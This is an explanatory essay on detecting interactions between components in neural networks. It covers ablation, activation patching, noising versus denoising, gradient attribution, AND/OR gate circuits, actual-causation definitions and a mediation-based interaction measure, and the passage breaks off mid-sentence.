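# Detecting interactions and conjunctive causes inside neural networks

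## How network components are tested, and what a conjunctive cause is

Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained neural network's internal parts, not just its behaviour, to learn how it computes its answers. In the field's basic experiment, a researcher removes one part or replaces its value, runs the network, and concludes that the part mattered if the output changes a lot.

Testing one part at a time can give misleading results when parts work together. A part may do nothing without another part. It may also have a backup that takes over when it is removed, so its removal changes little even though it was doing the job (researchers call this redundancy). Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. Psychologists who study how people learn about causes use the term conjunctive cause for two or more factors that produce or prevent an effect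 by acting together.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these layers in a way that much later work has adopted. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons). An attention layer consists of several attention heads that operate in parallel, each moving information from one token's vector to another's. An MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately.

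Both sorts of layer take their input from the vector and add their output to it, rather than replacing it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own and works as a shared channel between layers. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

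Although the outputs add, their effects may not, because the later layers that read the sum are not linear. How strongly a head links two tokens depends on a product of what the stream contains at each of them, and an MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to its input. The effect of one contribution can therefore depend on what else is in the stream. However, a single head operates on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can write to entirely separate parts and never interact.

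Heads and MLP layers are coarse units. To get finer ones, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions. It rebuilds a layer's activations (the numbers that flow through the layer on a given input) from a few of these directions at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one property of the input. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses 16,384 features per layer for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and keeps 32 of them active. Each active feature adds its direction times a coefficient, so setting the coefficient to zero removes that feature's share of the activation.

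Unlike heads, features depend on the autoencoder used to find them. A second autoencoder trained on the same layer from a different random start may split one of the first autoencoder's features into several. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies image models, therefore tests replacements made of up to eight features as well as one-to-one matches. Such splitting complicates the study of interactions, because two features that act together in one autoencoder's dictionary might be a single feature in another's.

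The word "component" covers all of these units: any internal part that a researcher can test separately, whether head, MLP layer or feature.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its activation during a run and observing what changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses the causal inference notation M(x | do(a = ã)), which means that the network M runs on input x while the experimenter forces the activation a to take the value ã. The "do" marks a value set by intervention rather than one that occurs on its own.

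The experimenter still has to choose ã. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which is easy but arbitrary. If a component's output is normally far from zero, the later layers may receive an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation inserts its activation from another input. Miller and colleagues favour these two methods because they keep the network closer to its usual activations and delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. They leave in place whatever stays constant, such as generic grammar processing.

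In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on a deliberately chosen second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", whose answer is "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one place, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved Louvre activation. Later layers then compute from the altered value. The researcher compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris", then repeats the procedure for the next MLP layer. Layers whose patch shifts the answer towards "Paris" have something to do with the landmark or with recalling where it is.

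The second prompt determines what such an experiment can detect. Both sentences are in English and state where a famous building is, so a component that responds only to the language has the same activation in both runs, and patching it does nothing. If the researcher uses "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the patches locate the language components and may miss the landmark ones. A null result from patching therefore shows only that a component plays no role in the difference between the two prompts, and the component may still contribute to the output.

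Activations can be patched in either direction. The Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt, since it produces the behaviour under study, and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted prompt. Noising runs the clean prompt with a corrupted activation inserted. If the model stops answering "Rome", the component was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with a clean activation inserted, to test whether the component is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric, because either can miss components that the other catches, depending on whether the components combine like an AND gate or an OR gate. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that noising is the current default for scoring how important a component is.

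Researchers usually measure how far the answer moved by the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by a common total, so this difference equals the log odds of Rome over Paris, log(P(Rome)/P(Paris)). For example, if the difference is 5 in the clean run and 2 after noising one MLP layer, that layer's effect is 3.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, mainly because of how the residual stream works. Each component adds a vector to the stream, and so (up to a normalisation step) it adds some amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components have contributed. Probabilities don't add in this way. By their account, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead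 in denoising, because the corrupted run already puts a high probability on the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model and pushes its output towards uniform will therefore look like a partial recovery.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Patching takes a separate run for every component, and with thousands of features per layer the runs pile up. Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output score y changes as the activation a changes, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all components at once. Multiplying it by the change that an ablation would make gives an estimate of the ablation's effect:

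Δy ≈ (∂y/∂a) · (ã − a)

This method, called attribution, estimates what ablation measures without running each test. The formula is the first term of a Taylor expansion, so it is exact only where the output changes linearly between a and ã. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats high attribution scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation.

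The estimates can be decent for single features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared them with real ablations in four model-autoencoder pairs. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. But the first-order estimate for ablating two components together is the sum of their separate estimates. It leaves out any interaction between them, because interactions appear only in the higher-order terms that the estimate drops.

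### Conjunctive causes and the interaction contrast

A conjunctive cause is two or more factors that produce an effect in combination. The psychologists Novick and Cheng introduce the idea in *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (2004) with examples such as lighting a match, which requires both striking it and oxygen, and influenza, which often requires both a virus and low resistance. They think most causes in the real world are conjunctive.

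*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes a related notion from philosophy, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In Mackie's example, a short-circuit sets a house on fire only in combination with flammable material and the lack of a well-placed sprinkler, while an overturned oil stove could have started a fire without any short-circuit. Similarly, a network component may produce an output only in combination with other components, and the network may have another route to the same output.

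The standard way to put a number on such dependence compares four situations. Write e for the effect and i and j for two candidate causes. The interaction contrast is the effect of i when j is present, minus the effect of i when j is absent:

[P(e|i,j) − P(e|not-i,j)] − [P(e|i,not-j) − P(e|not-i,not-j)]

or, with the brackets removed,

P(e|i,j) − P(e|not-i,j) − P(e|i,not-j) + P(e|not-i,not-j).

Suppose a match lights nine times out of ten when struck in air and never lights in the other three situations. The contrast is then 0.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.9. In a model that Novick and Cheng proposed in the early 1990s and later gave up, i and j interact to produce e if the contrast is clearly above zero, interact to prevent e if it is clearly below zero, and otherwise influence e independently. Epidemiologists use the same formula as a primary measure of interaction.

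For a network, the four situations are four runs: one with both components intact, one with i ablated, one with j ablated, and one with both ablated. A run on a fixed prompt is normally deterministic, so an output score such as the logit difference replaces the probability. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compute the same sum over four runs, with everything that bypasses a component as the second factor. To use invented numbers again, two heads that are useless without each other might give logit differences of 4, 0, 0 and 0, for a contrast of +4. Two heads that can each produce the full effect alone might give 4, 4, 4 and 0, for a contrast of −4. If each head independently contributes 2, the runs give 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the contrast is zero.

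The −4 is a little odd because, under the sign convention above, it means that the interaction between the two heads prevents the answer that each of them produces.

### What "purely covariational" means

Novick and Cheng would trace that oddity to the type of account behind the contrast. They call an account purely covariational if it infers causes only from patterns in observed outcomes, without supposing that unobserved causal relations produced them. The term does not mean "merely correlational", which is a complaint about data that didn't come from an experiment.

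In their example of mere correlation, blooming daffodils and morning school bells together coincide with flattened snakes on the road, because snakes like to sun themselves on warm asphalt on spring mornings. Ringing a school bell in winter, in a greenhouse full of daffodils, would flatten no snakes, so this intervention would show that the combination isn't the cause. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations, can similarly pick out features that merely accompany a behaviour. When Guo and colleagues used probes to predict what removing a feature would do, the predicted direction was right in only 17 to 35% of cases, worse than a coin toss. Ablation avoids this problem because the researcher sets the activation and observes what follows.

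But intervening doesn't remove every difficulty. If no patient in a controlled trial of a headache drug gets a headache, on the drug or on the placebo, the difference between the groups is zero. This doesn't show that the drug is useless, because there were no headaches for it to prevent. Experimenters know to avoid such trials, but Novick and Cheng argue that this knowledge comes from outside the measure. The difference is zero whether the drug is useless or had no chance to work, and telling these cases apart requires assuming that the drug can only prevent headaches that would otherwise occur. They also make the stronger claim that, even in a well-designed experiment, a measure based only on covariation can indicate an interaction between two causes that act independently. They propose inferring causal power instead, which is the probability that a cause, when present, produces or prevents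 the effect by itself.

Novick and Cheng wrote about human causal learning, so applying their term "purely covariational" to networks extends their idea. Ablation is an intervention, so its scores are not merely correlational, but they are still differences between observed outputs. If a researcher only compares outputs and assumes nothing about how the components produce them, the scores are purely covariational in Novick and Cheng's sense. The same is true of an interaction contrast over four ablation runs.

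The boundary is not sharp. A researcher who chooses the logit difference because components add their outputs to a shared stream has already assumed something about how the network works. The label is also less clearly a criticism here than in medicine, where the causal relations behind the data are hidden. In a network, those relations are in the weights, which anyone with a copy can inspect, even if few people can interpret them.

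The remaining questions are whether ablation, patching and the gradient shortcuts can find the interactions inside a network, and which account of causation correctly defines an interaction.

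## The view that testing one component at a time is enough

Researchers usually start by testing components one at a time, and there is a strong case for doing so, partly because it takes much less compute than testing combinations. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that activation patching takes O(nk) forward passes for n data points and k components, so doubling the number of components only doubles the number of passes. GPT-2 small, a language model often used in interpretability research, has 144 attention heads. Testing each head takes 144 patched runs per prompt, while testing every pair takes 10,296 and every group of three takes 487,344. A layer with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs.

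Gradient estimates further reduce the computation needed to test each component. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers use them to choose which components to test with exact patching.

The other part of the case is that components may simply add up. If their effects on the logit difference add, then for any two heads i and j

effect of removing i and j = effect of removing i + effect of removing j,

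and likewise for larger groups. The k single tests then fix the outcome of all 2^k combinations, and a joint test would teach nobody anything.

Heimersheim and Nanda think most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but can't easily multiply it by 1.5. They prefer the logit difference as a measure for the same reason. They offer additivity as a rule of thumb that works well in their experience, with exceptions.

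A single test can still detect a component that has backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the ablated component's contribution. The remaining 30% was still visible, so a single test would have understated the component's role but still detected it.

Defenders of this view also don't have to claim that single tests are enough on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tests components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, which patches everything outside the suspected group at once to check that the behaviour persists. Researchers can use single tests to find candidate components, then use the group test to check for flaws in the list.

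### How well gradients predict single ablations

Guo and colleagues tested the gradient shortcut on features. Their attribution score is the estimate described earlier (activation change times gradient), averaged over prompts. If a feature has activation 3 at one token and the output rises by 0.2 per unit along the feature's direction, the predicted effect of removing the feature there is −0.6.

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks ranged from country capitals to two-digit subtraction. The output score was the log probability of the right answer, standardised within each task. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe from a feature's activation at the last token to the output score, and used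 its slope to predict the effect of an ablation.

The gradient predicted the sign correctly 91 to 97% of the time, with the lowest rate in Gemma-2-2B and the highest in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure deserves less weight because that model contributed only 23 of the 756 selected feature-task pairs. The probes were correct 17 to 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. A probe that reads only the last token predicts zero for any feature that never fires there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected pairs had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction at or near zero.

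An example from Guo and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by a method based on observed activations barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the finding but adds no independent support.

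The estimate becomes less accurate as the push gets larger. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations a short way along a feature's direction, the estimate was nearly exact. When they scaled the push to the feature's largest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, most of the real effects differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's magnitude.

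They also assembled sets of up to ten features with high attributions and ablated each set as a whole on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, these sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. A shortlist built from the scores of single features can therefore be a good guide to which groups matter. This doesn't show that the effects of the features in a group add, because a group can have a large effect even when they don't.

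The results have a more basic limit as evidence that single tests are enough, because Guo and colleagues checked gradients against single ablations. If a redundant partner hides a feature's role, removing the feature has little effect and its gradient is also small, so the two methods agree even though both miss the role. The sign comparison also excludes ablations with no effect at all. The study supports using gradients in place of single ablations, but it can't show that single ablations find everything. Guo and colleagues don't claim that they do, and they treat whether a feature is necessary, sufficient or the sole mechanism as a broader question.

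### AND and OR under noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show what testing one component at a time misses. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted prompt.

Suppose C = A AND B. Noising either A or B turns C off and breaks the behaviour. In the denoising experiment, restoring only A in the corrupted run leaves B off, so C stays off and A looks irrelevant. Restoring only B fails for the same reason.

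With C = A OR B, the results reverse. Noising A doesn't change C, because B keeps it on. Restoring A in the corrupted run is enough to turn C on.

| Circuit | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C turns off: both inputs found | C stays off: neither found |
| C = A OR B | C stays on: neither input found | C turns on: both found |

Patching C has an effect in all four experiments, so a sweep in the wrong direction finds C but does not reveal that C depends on A and B.

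The two pairs of heads in the previous section's invented example illustrate this. In one pair, the heads produce a logit difference of 4 together and 0 otherwise. Noising assigns an effect of 4 to each head, for a total of 8, which is twice the actual difference, while denoising assigns 0 to each. In the other pair, either head alone produces the full difference of 4, so noising assigns 0 to each and denoising assigns 4. The two procedures both assign 2 to each head only when the heads contribute 2 each independently. A gap between a component's noising and denoising effects is therefore a sign of interaction, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measure INT is this gap.

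Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the head's output and the embedding of "Peace" form an AND. Restoring the neuron alone repairs the behaviour because its clean value was computed from clean inputs. A component that is sufficient in a denoising test may therefore depend on earlier components that the test doesn't reveal.

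They expect real transformers to have AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel, as backup heads do.

A researcher can still avoid testing pairs by running both sweeps. This takes 2k runs per prompt instead of k, and in these small circuits each sweep detects what the other misses.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this into a method for finding circuits. A circuit here is a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Chen and colleagues classify the connections that feed a component into three types: AND gates need all their inputs, OR gates need any one of them, and ADDER gates sum them. Noising should recover complete AND and ADDER gates, and denoising should recover complete OR and ADDER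 gates. They therefore find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare them:

- connections only in the noising circuit are AND inputs;
- connections only in the denoising circuit are OR inputs;
- connections in both are ADDER inputs.

They first checked the idea on a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads each output 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) behaves as an AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) as an OR, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With both heads on, x = 2. The OR function is flat there, so the gradient is zero for both heads, even though removing both lowers the output by 1. The AND function has a slope of 1 there, so the gradient correctly predicts that removing either head lowers the output by 1. But the two predictions add to 2, and removing both heads also lowers the output by only 1.

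The main experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks. In one, the network must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two test whether it picks a later year for the end of a war and whether it matches "themselves" to a plural subject. Chen and colleagues ran three existing search algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time and permanently discards those whose removal has little effect, EAP uses gradients to score connections, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep.

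With noising alone, the algorithms fail on OR gates in different ways. ACDC discards whichever input it tests first, because the other still activates the gate, and then keeps the other. EdgePruning also tends to keep one input, and which one depends on its starting values. EAP finds neither. The resulting circuits are partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits per setting from different random seeds and counted the connections on which the circuits differed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, this count was higher for noising-only circuits than for combined circuits, by about 22 connections with ACDC, 90 with EdgePruning and 5 with EAP. At 5,000 connections, the differences were 127, 510 and 15.

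Removing a combined circuit from the network also damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit captured more of the alternatives. But when Chen and colleagues ran each circuit on its own, the two reproduced the network's behaviour about equally well overall. They concede that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. A confirmatory test may not detect a missing input for the same reason, because a circuit with only one of two interchangeable inputs still works.

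To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the output distribution. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR input had little effect, and removing two ADDER inputs had a much larger effect than removing one. This is decent evidence that the labels reflect real differences in how inputs combine, though the check itself relies on removing two connections together.

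The sorting also depends on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 connections against a noising circuit of 100, and settled on equal numbers. Even then, the mix of gates depended on the algorithm. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of the three types, while EAP and EdgePruning returned far fewer OR connections. These proportions are therefore not a reliable measure of how common each type of interaction is in GPT-2. However, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which favours the single-component view.

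Running both procedures still misses some causes, such as a conjunction with a backup, C = (A AND B) OR D. Mackie's house fire has this structure, because it could start from a short-circuit near flammable material or from an oil stove. Noising A doesn't change C, because D keeps C on. Denoising A doesn't change C either, because B is still off. The same holds for B, so the two sweeps together find only D. Chen and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that the component receiving the inputs connects directly to the output. A greedy search might still find A and B if it discarded D first, but if it discarded A first, it would then discard B and keep D.

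### Mueller's objection

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the theory of causation behind ablation. On a simple counterfactual theory, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. This fails under overdetermination, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown, so the theory implies that neither throw broke it.

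Two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum activation. Once one has done so, the other adds little, so a researcher who ablates them separately sees two small effects. The neurons can have different functions. Mueller imagines one that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. They could look redundant on a narrow set of prompts, but a researcher could distinguish them with more varied prompts.

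Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause acts and also keeps another from acting. His example of preemption is backup heads. Researchers can look for preempted components by ablating the ones they already know about and testing again. They have no such starting point with overdetermination, and he thinks some search over sets of components may be necessary.

His other complaint is that dependence at each link of a causal chain doesn't guarantee dependence from end to end. Suppose a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. The hiker's survival still doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. An effect on the final output can therefore be a poor test of whether a component belongs in the explanation.

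Mueller illustrates this with the way Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found an attention feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but its circuit diagram showed nothing feeding into that feature. When Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the final answer, he found features for particular numbers, which fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The original search missed these features because it kept only those that changed the final answer. But keeping every local dependence soon makes the diagram too large to read. Mueller's search also found features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the particular texts he used.

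Some might accept missing a few components in exchange for a faster search. Mueller answers that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would miss the same kinds every time. Another defense is that effects in networks are continuous, so a partial cause will still have a measurable effect. He agrees that this helps, but researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and a redundant component's effect can fall below it.

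In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when several components push the output the same way, their effects would usually add, which leaves each component detectable. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 small are suggestive, but that model is tiny by current standards, and removing one connection could have a small effect either because another cause was already active or because a backup became active after the removal. Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active and also injecting a high activation when it is inactive, which is close to running both sweeps.

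### Halpern and Pearl's reply, and its price

Mueller wants to keep counterfactuals, and there is a well-developed way to do so. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an actual cause as something the effect depends on in some suitable variation of the real situation. In outline, X is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, the outcome would change if X changed while certain other factors were held fixed, and no smaller part of X passes the same test. The factors held fixed are called the contingency. The original definition allows them to take values they didn't really have, subject to further conditions that prevent abuse.

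This handles the case where Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle's breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. The same argument shows that Billy's was too. In a network, the researcher ablates B and then tests A, and vice versa. This finds both inputs of an OR gate, but it is no longer a single-component test.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later required the variables in the contingency to keep their actual values. This version handles backups well. If a backup head becomes active only when the main head is ablated, the researcher can hold the backup at its normal, quiet value while ablating the main head, which reveals the main head's full effect. But when two simultaneous causes are each sufficient, the definition counts neither as a cause on its own. If lightning and an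 arsonist each start a fire big enough to burn down a forest, the forest still burns when the lightning is removed and the arsonist's fire is held fixed. The lightning and the arsonist together count as a cause, and each is only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) uses this example and gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

If the forest burns only when lightning and arson occur together, the modified definition counts each as an actual cause by itself, with responsibility 1, because each is necessary. It doesn't count the pair as a cause, because the pair isn't minimal. It names a joint cause only when either factor would have been enough. These verdicts are nearly the reverse of what Novick and Cheng mean by a conjunctive cause. *What caused what?* (2017) defends a rival account, based on integrated information theory and intended for systems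 such as neural networks and logic circuits. That account identifies the conjunction itself as the cause of an AND gate's output.

The search for causes is also computationally hard. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete under the original definition when all variables are binary, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They prove that the problem is harder still under a later revision of the definition, which came before Halpern's 2015 version.

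In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) apply the modified definition to a network's predictions, with the input variables rather than the network's internal components as the candidate causes. In their running example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk partly because of negative cashflow. Changing only cashflow doesn't alter the rating, because the change also affects the applicant's unsecured exposure, which pushes the risk back up. When exposure is held at its actual value, changing cashflow does alter the rating, so cashflow is identified as a cause. Similarly, ablating an attention head can activate a backup head that compensates for it, which hides the first head's effect unless the backup head is held at its original activation.

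An exhaustive search gives each variable one of three roles: changed as part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to respond. With n variables, there are up to 3^n possibilities. Strobel and colleagues avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds on the network's output for whole groups of possibilities at once. On synthetic problems with a 180-second limit, their method finished every run up to 28 variables (at most about 2.3 × 10^13 possibilities) and none at 34. Brute force stopped finishing at 22. Of 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns only one would often miss others.

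The running time depended little on the size of the network but heavily on the number of candidate variables, so the method would be hard to apply to internal components. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone would give 3^144 possibilities, roughly 10^68. Strobel and colleagues solved some problems with 56 variables by limiting causes to eight variables, but on their benchmarks such a limit would have kept only 59.4% of the causes that the unrestricted search found. Their method also needs a yes-or-no outcome, so they had to decide how large a change in the output counts as a different prediction. An interpretability researcher who works with logit differences would face the same choice.

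### What a single test supports

In a network of k components, each either clean or corrupted, the other components can form 2^(k−1) different backgrounds for the one being tested. Noising measures the component's effect when the others start out clean, and denoising measures it when they start out corrupted. If effects add, the background doesn't matter and one measurement is enough. If they don't, a measurement describes the effect in its own background, including whatever later components do in response. Agreement between noising and denoising is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that effects add. In the conjunction with a backup, A has no effect in either experiment, yet it completely controls the output when B is on and D is off.

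Asiaee (2026) similarly argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a patching score is an average over the particular interventions the researcher ran. If noising one head lowers the logit difference by 3, the researcher can say that the head contributes 3 on these prompts, with this replacement value and the rest of the network running clean. An effect near zero supports an equally narrow claim. For a claim about a whole circuit, *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the result carries over to new examples.

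## The view that an interaction is a gap between joint and separate effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects, rather than picking one effect and treating the difference as error. They also extend the idea to groups, whose members interact to the extent that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Their theory comes from causal mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. In a network, the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one is the treatment, and the patched component is the mediator.

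### Four runs for one component

Information can reach the output without passing through a given component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call these routes the component's bypass. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream before the layer, plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, the bypass is the residual stream that runs past the layer. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it.

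The component and the bypass can each have a clean or corrupted activation, which makes four runs. The symbol a stands for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt, M for the component and Y for the output score.

| Run | Bypass | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
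| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) |

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which is what the component's clean activation adds when the bypass is corrupted. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), which is what the output loses without that activation when the bypass is clean:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The interaction between the component and its bypass is the difference:

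INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This is the interaction contrast again, with the component and its bypass as the two factors. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula for what the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls mediated interaction.

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, 3 after noising, 1.5 after denoising and 1 in the corrupted run. Then PIE is 0.5, NIE is 2 and INT is 1.5, so the component contributes four times as much when the rest of the network also runs on the clean prompt. The pure direct effect (PDE), through the bypass alone, is 3 − 1 = 2. PIE, PDE and INT add up to the total difference between the prompts, 0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.

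A total effect can consist entirely of interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so PIE and PDE are both zero even though the patient recovers.

Whether noising or denoising seems the purer measurement depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the noising effect as PIE inflated or deflated by INT, which makes denoising sound purer, but swapping the labels turns noising into denoising. PIE and NIE then swap and change sign, while INT keeps its value. PIE is "pure" only in the sense that the bypass stays at its corrupted values.

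### Why INT depends on curvature

INT can also be written exactly in terms of how the later layers respond to changes in the residual stream. Let z be the stream's vector at the point where the component writes to it, and let Ψ(z) be the output that the later layers compute from z. From the corrupted run, giving the component its clean activation moves z by δ_M, giving the bypass its clean value moves z by δ_B, and doing both moves z by δ_M + δ_B, so the values of z in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram.

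PIE is the change in output along one side of this parallelogram, and NIE is the change along the opposite side. The two sides have the same length and direction. If the output also has the same slope along both, PIE equals NIE and INT is zero. INT is therefore nonzero only if moving the bypass changes the output's slope in the component's direction.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, gives the rate at which the slope in one direction changes as z moves in another. With H̄ as the average Hessian over the parallelogram,

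INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

In words, INT is the component's change multiplied by the bypass's change, weighted by how strongly the later layers couple the two.

For example, let z have two coordinates and let Ψ = 0.5 · z₁ · z₂. The corrupted run has z = (1, 1), the component's clean activation adds 2 to z₁, and the bypass's clean value adds 3 to z₂. The output is 0.5 in the corrupted run, 1.5 with only the component clean, 2 with only the bypass clean, and 6 with both clean. PIE is 1, NIE is 4, and INT is 3, which equals 0.5 × 2 × 3. Attention scores are products of this kind, so such coupling can arise in many places in a transformer.

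The same formula gives an upper bound on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

The last factor is the maximum curvature in any direction at any point of the parallelogram. If a researcher chooses two more similar prompts, so that both changes halve, and the maximum curvature stays the same, the bound falls to a quarter. Similar prompts therefore tend to give a small INT regardless of the circuit's structure.

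INT is exactly zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of moving the component and the bypass add, as they do when Ψ is a constant plus a linear function on the parallelogram. INT can be zero in other cases too, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. An INT of zero therefore doesn't prove that the later layers handle the component and the bypass separately.

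The Hessian formula requires Ψ to be twice continuously differentiable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the usual components of a transformer, including softmax, layer normalisation and the GeLU activation function, meet this condition. ReLU does not, because it has a kink at zero, but the definition of INT from four runs still applies.

### Noising several components together

INT groups everything outside a component into one bypass. To find out which other components it interacts with, a researcher has to patch several at once.

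Let Y(∅) be the clean output and Y(C) the output after noising every component in a group C. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

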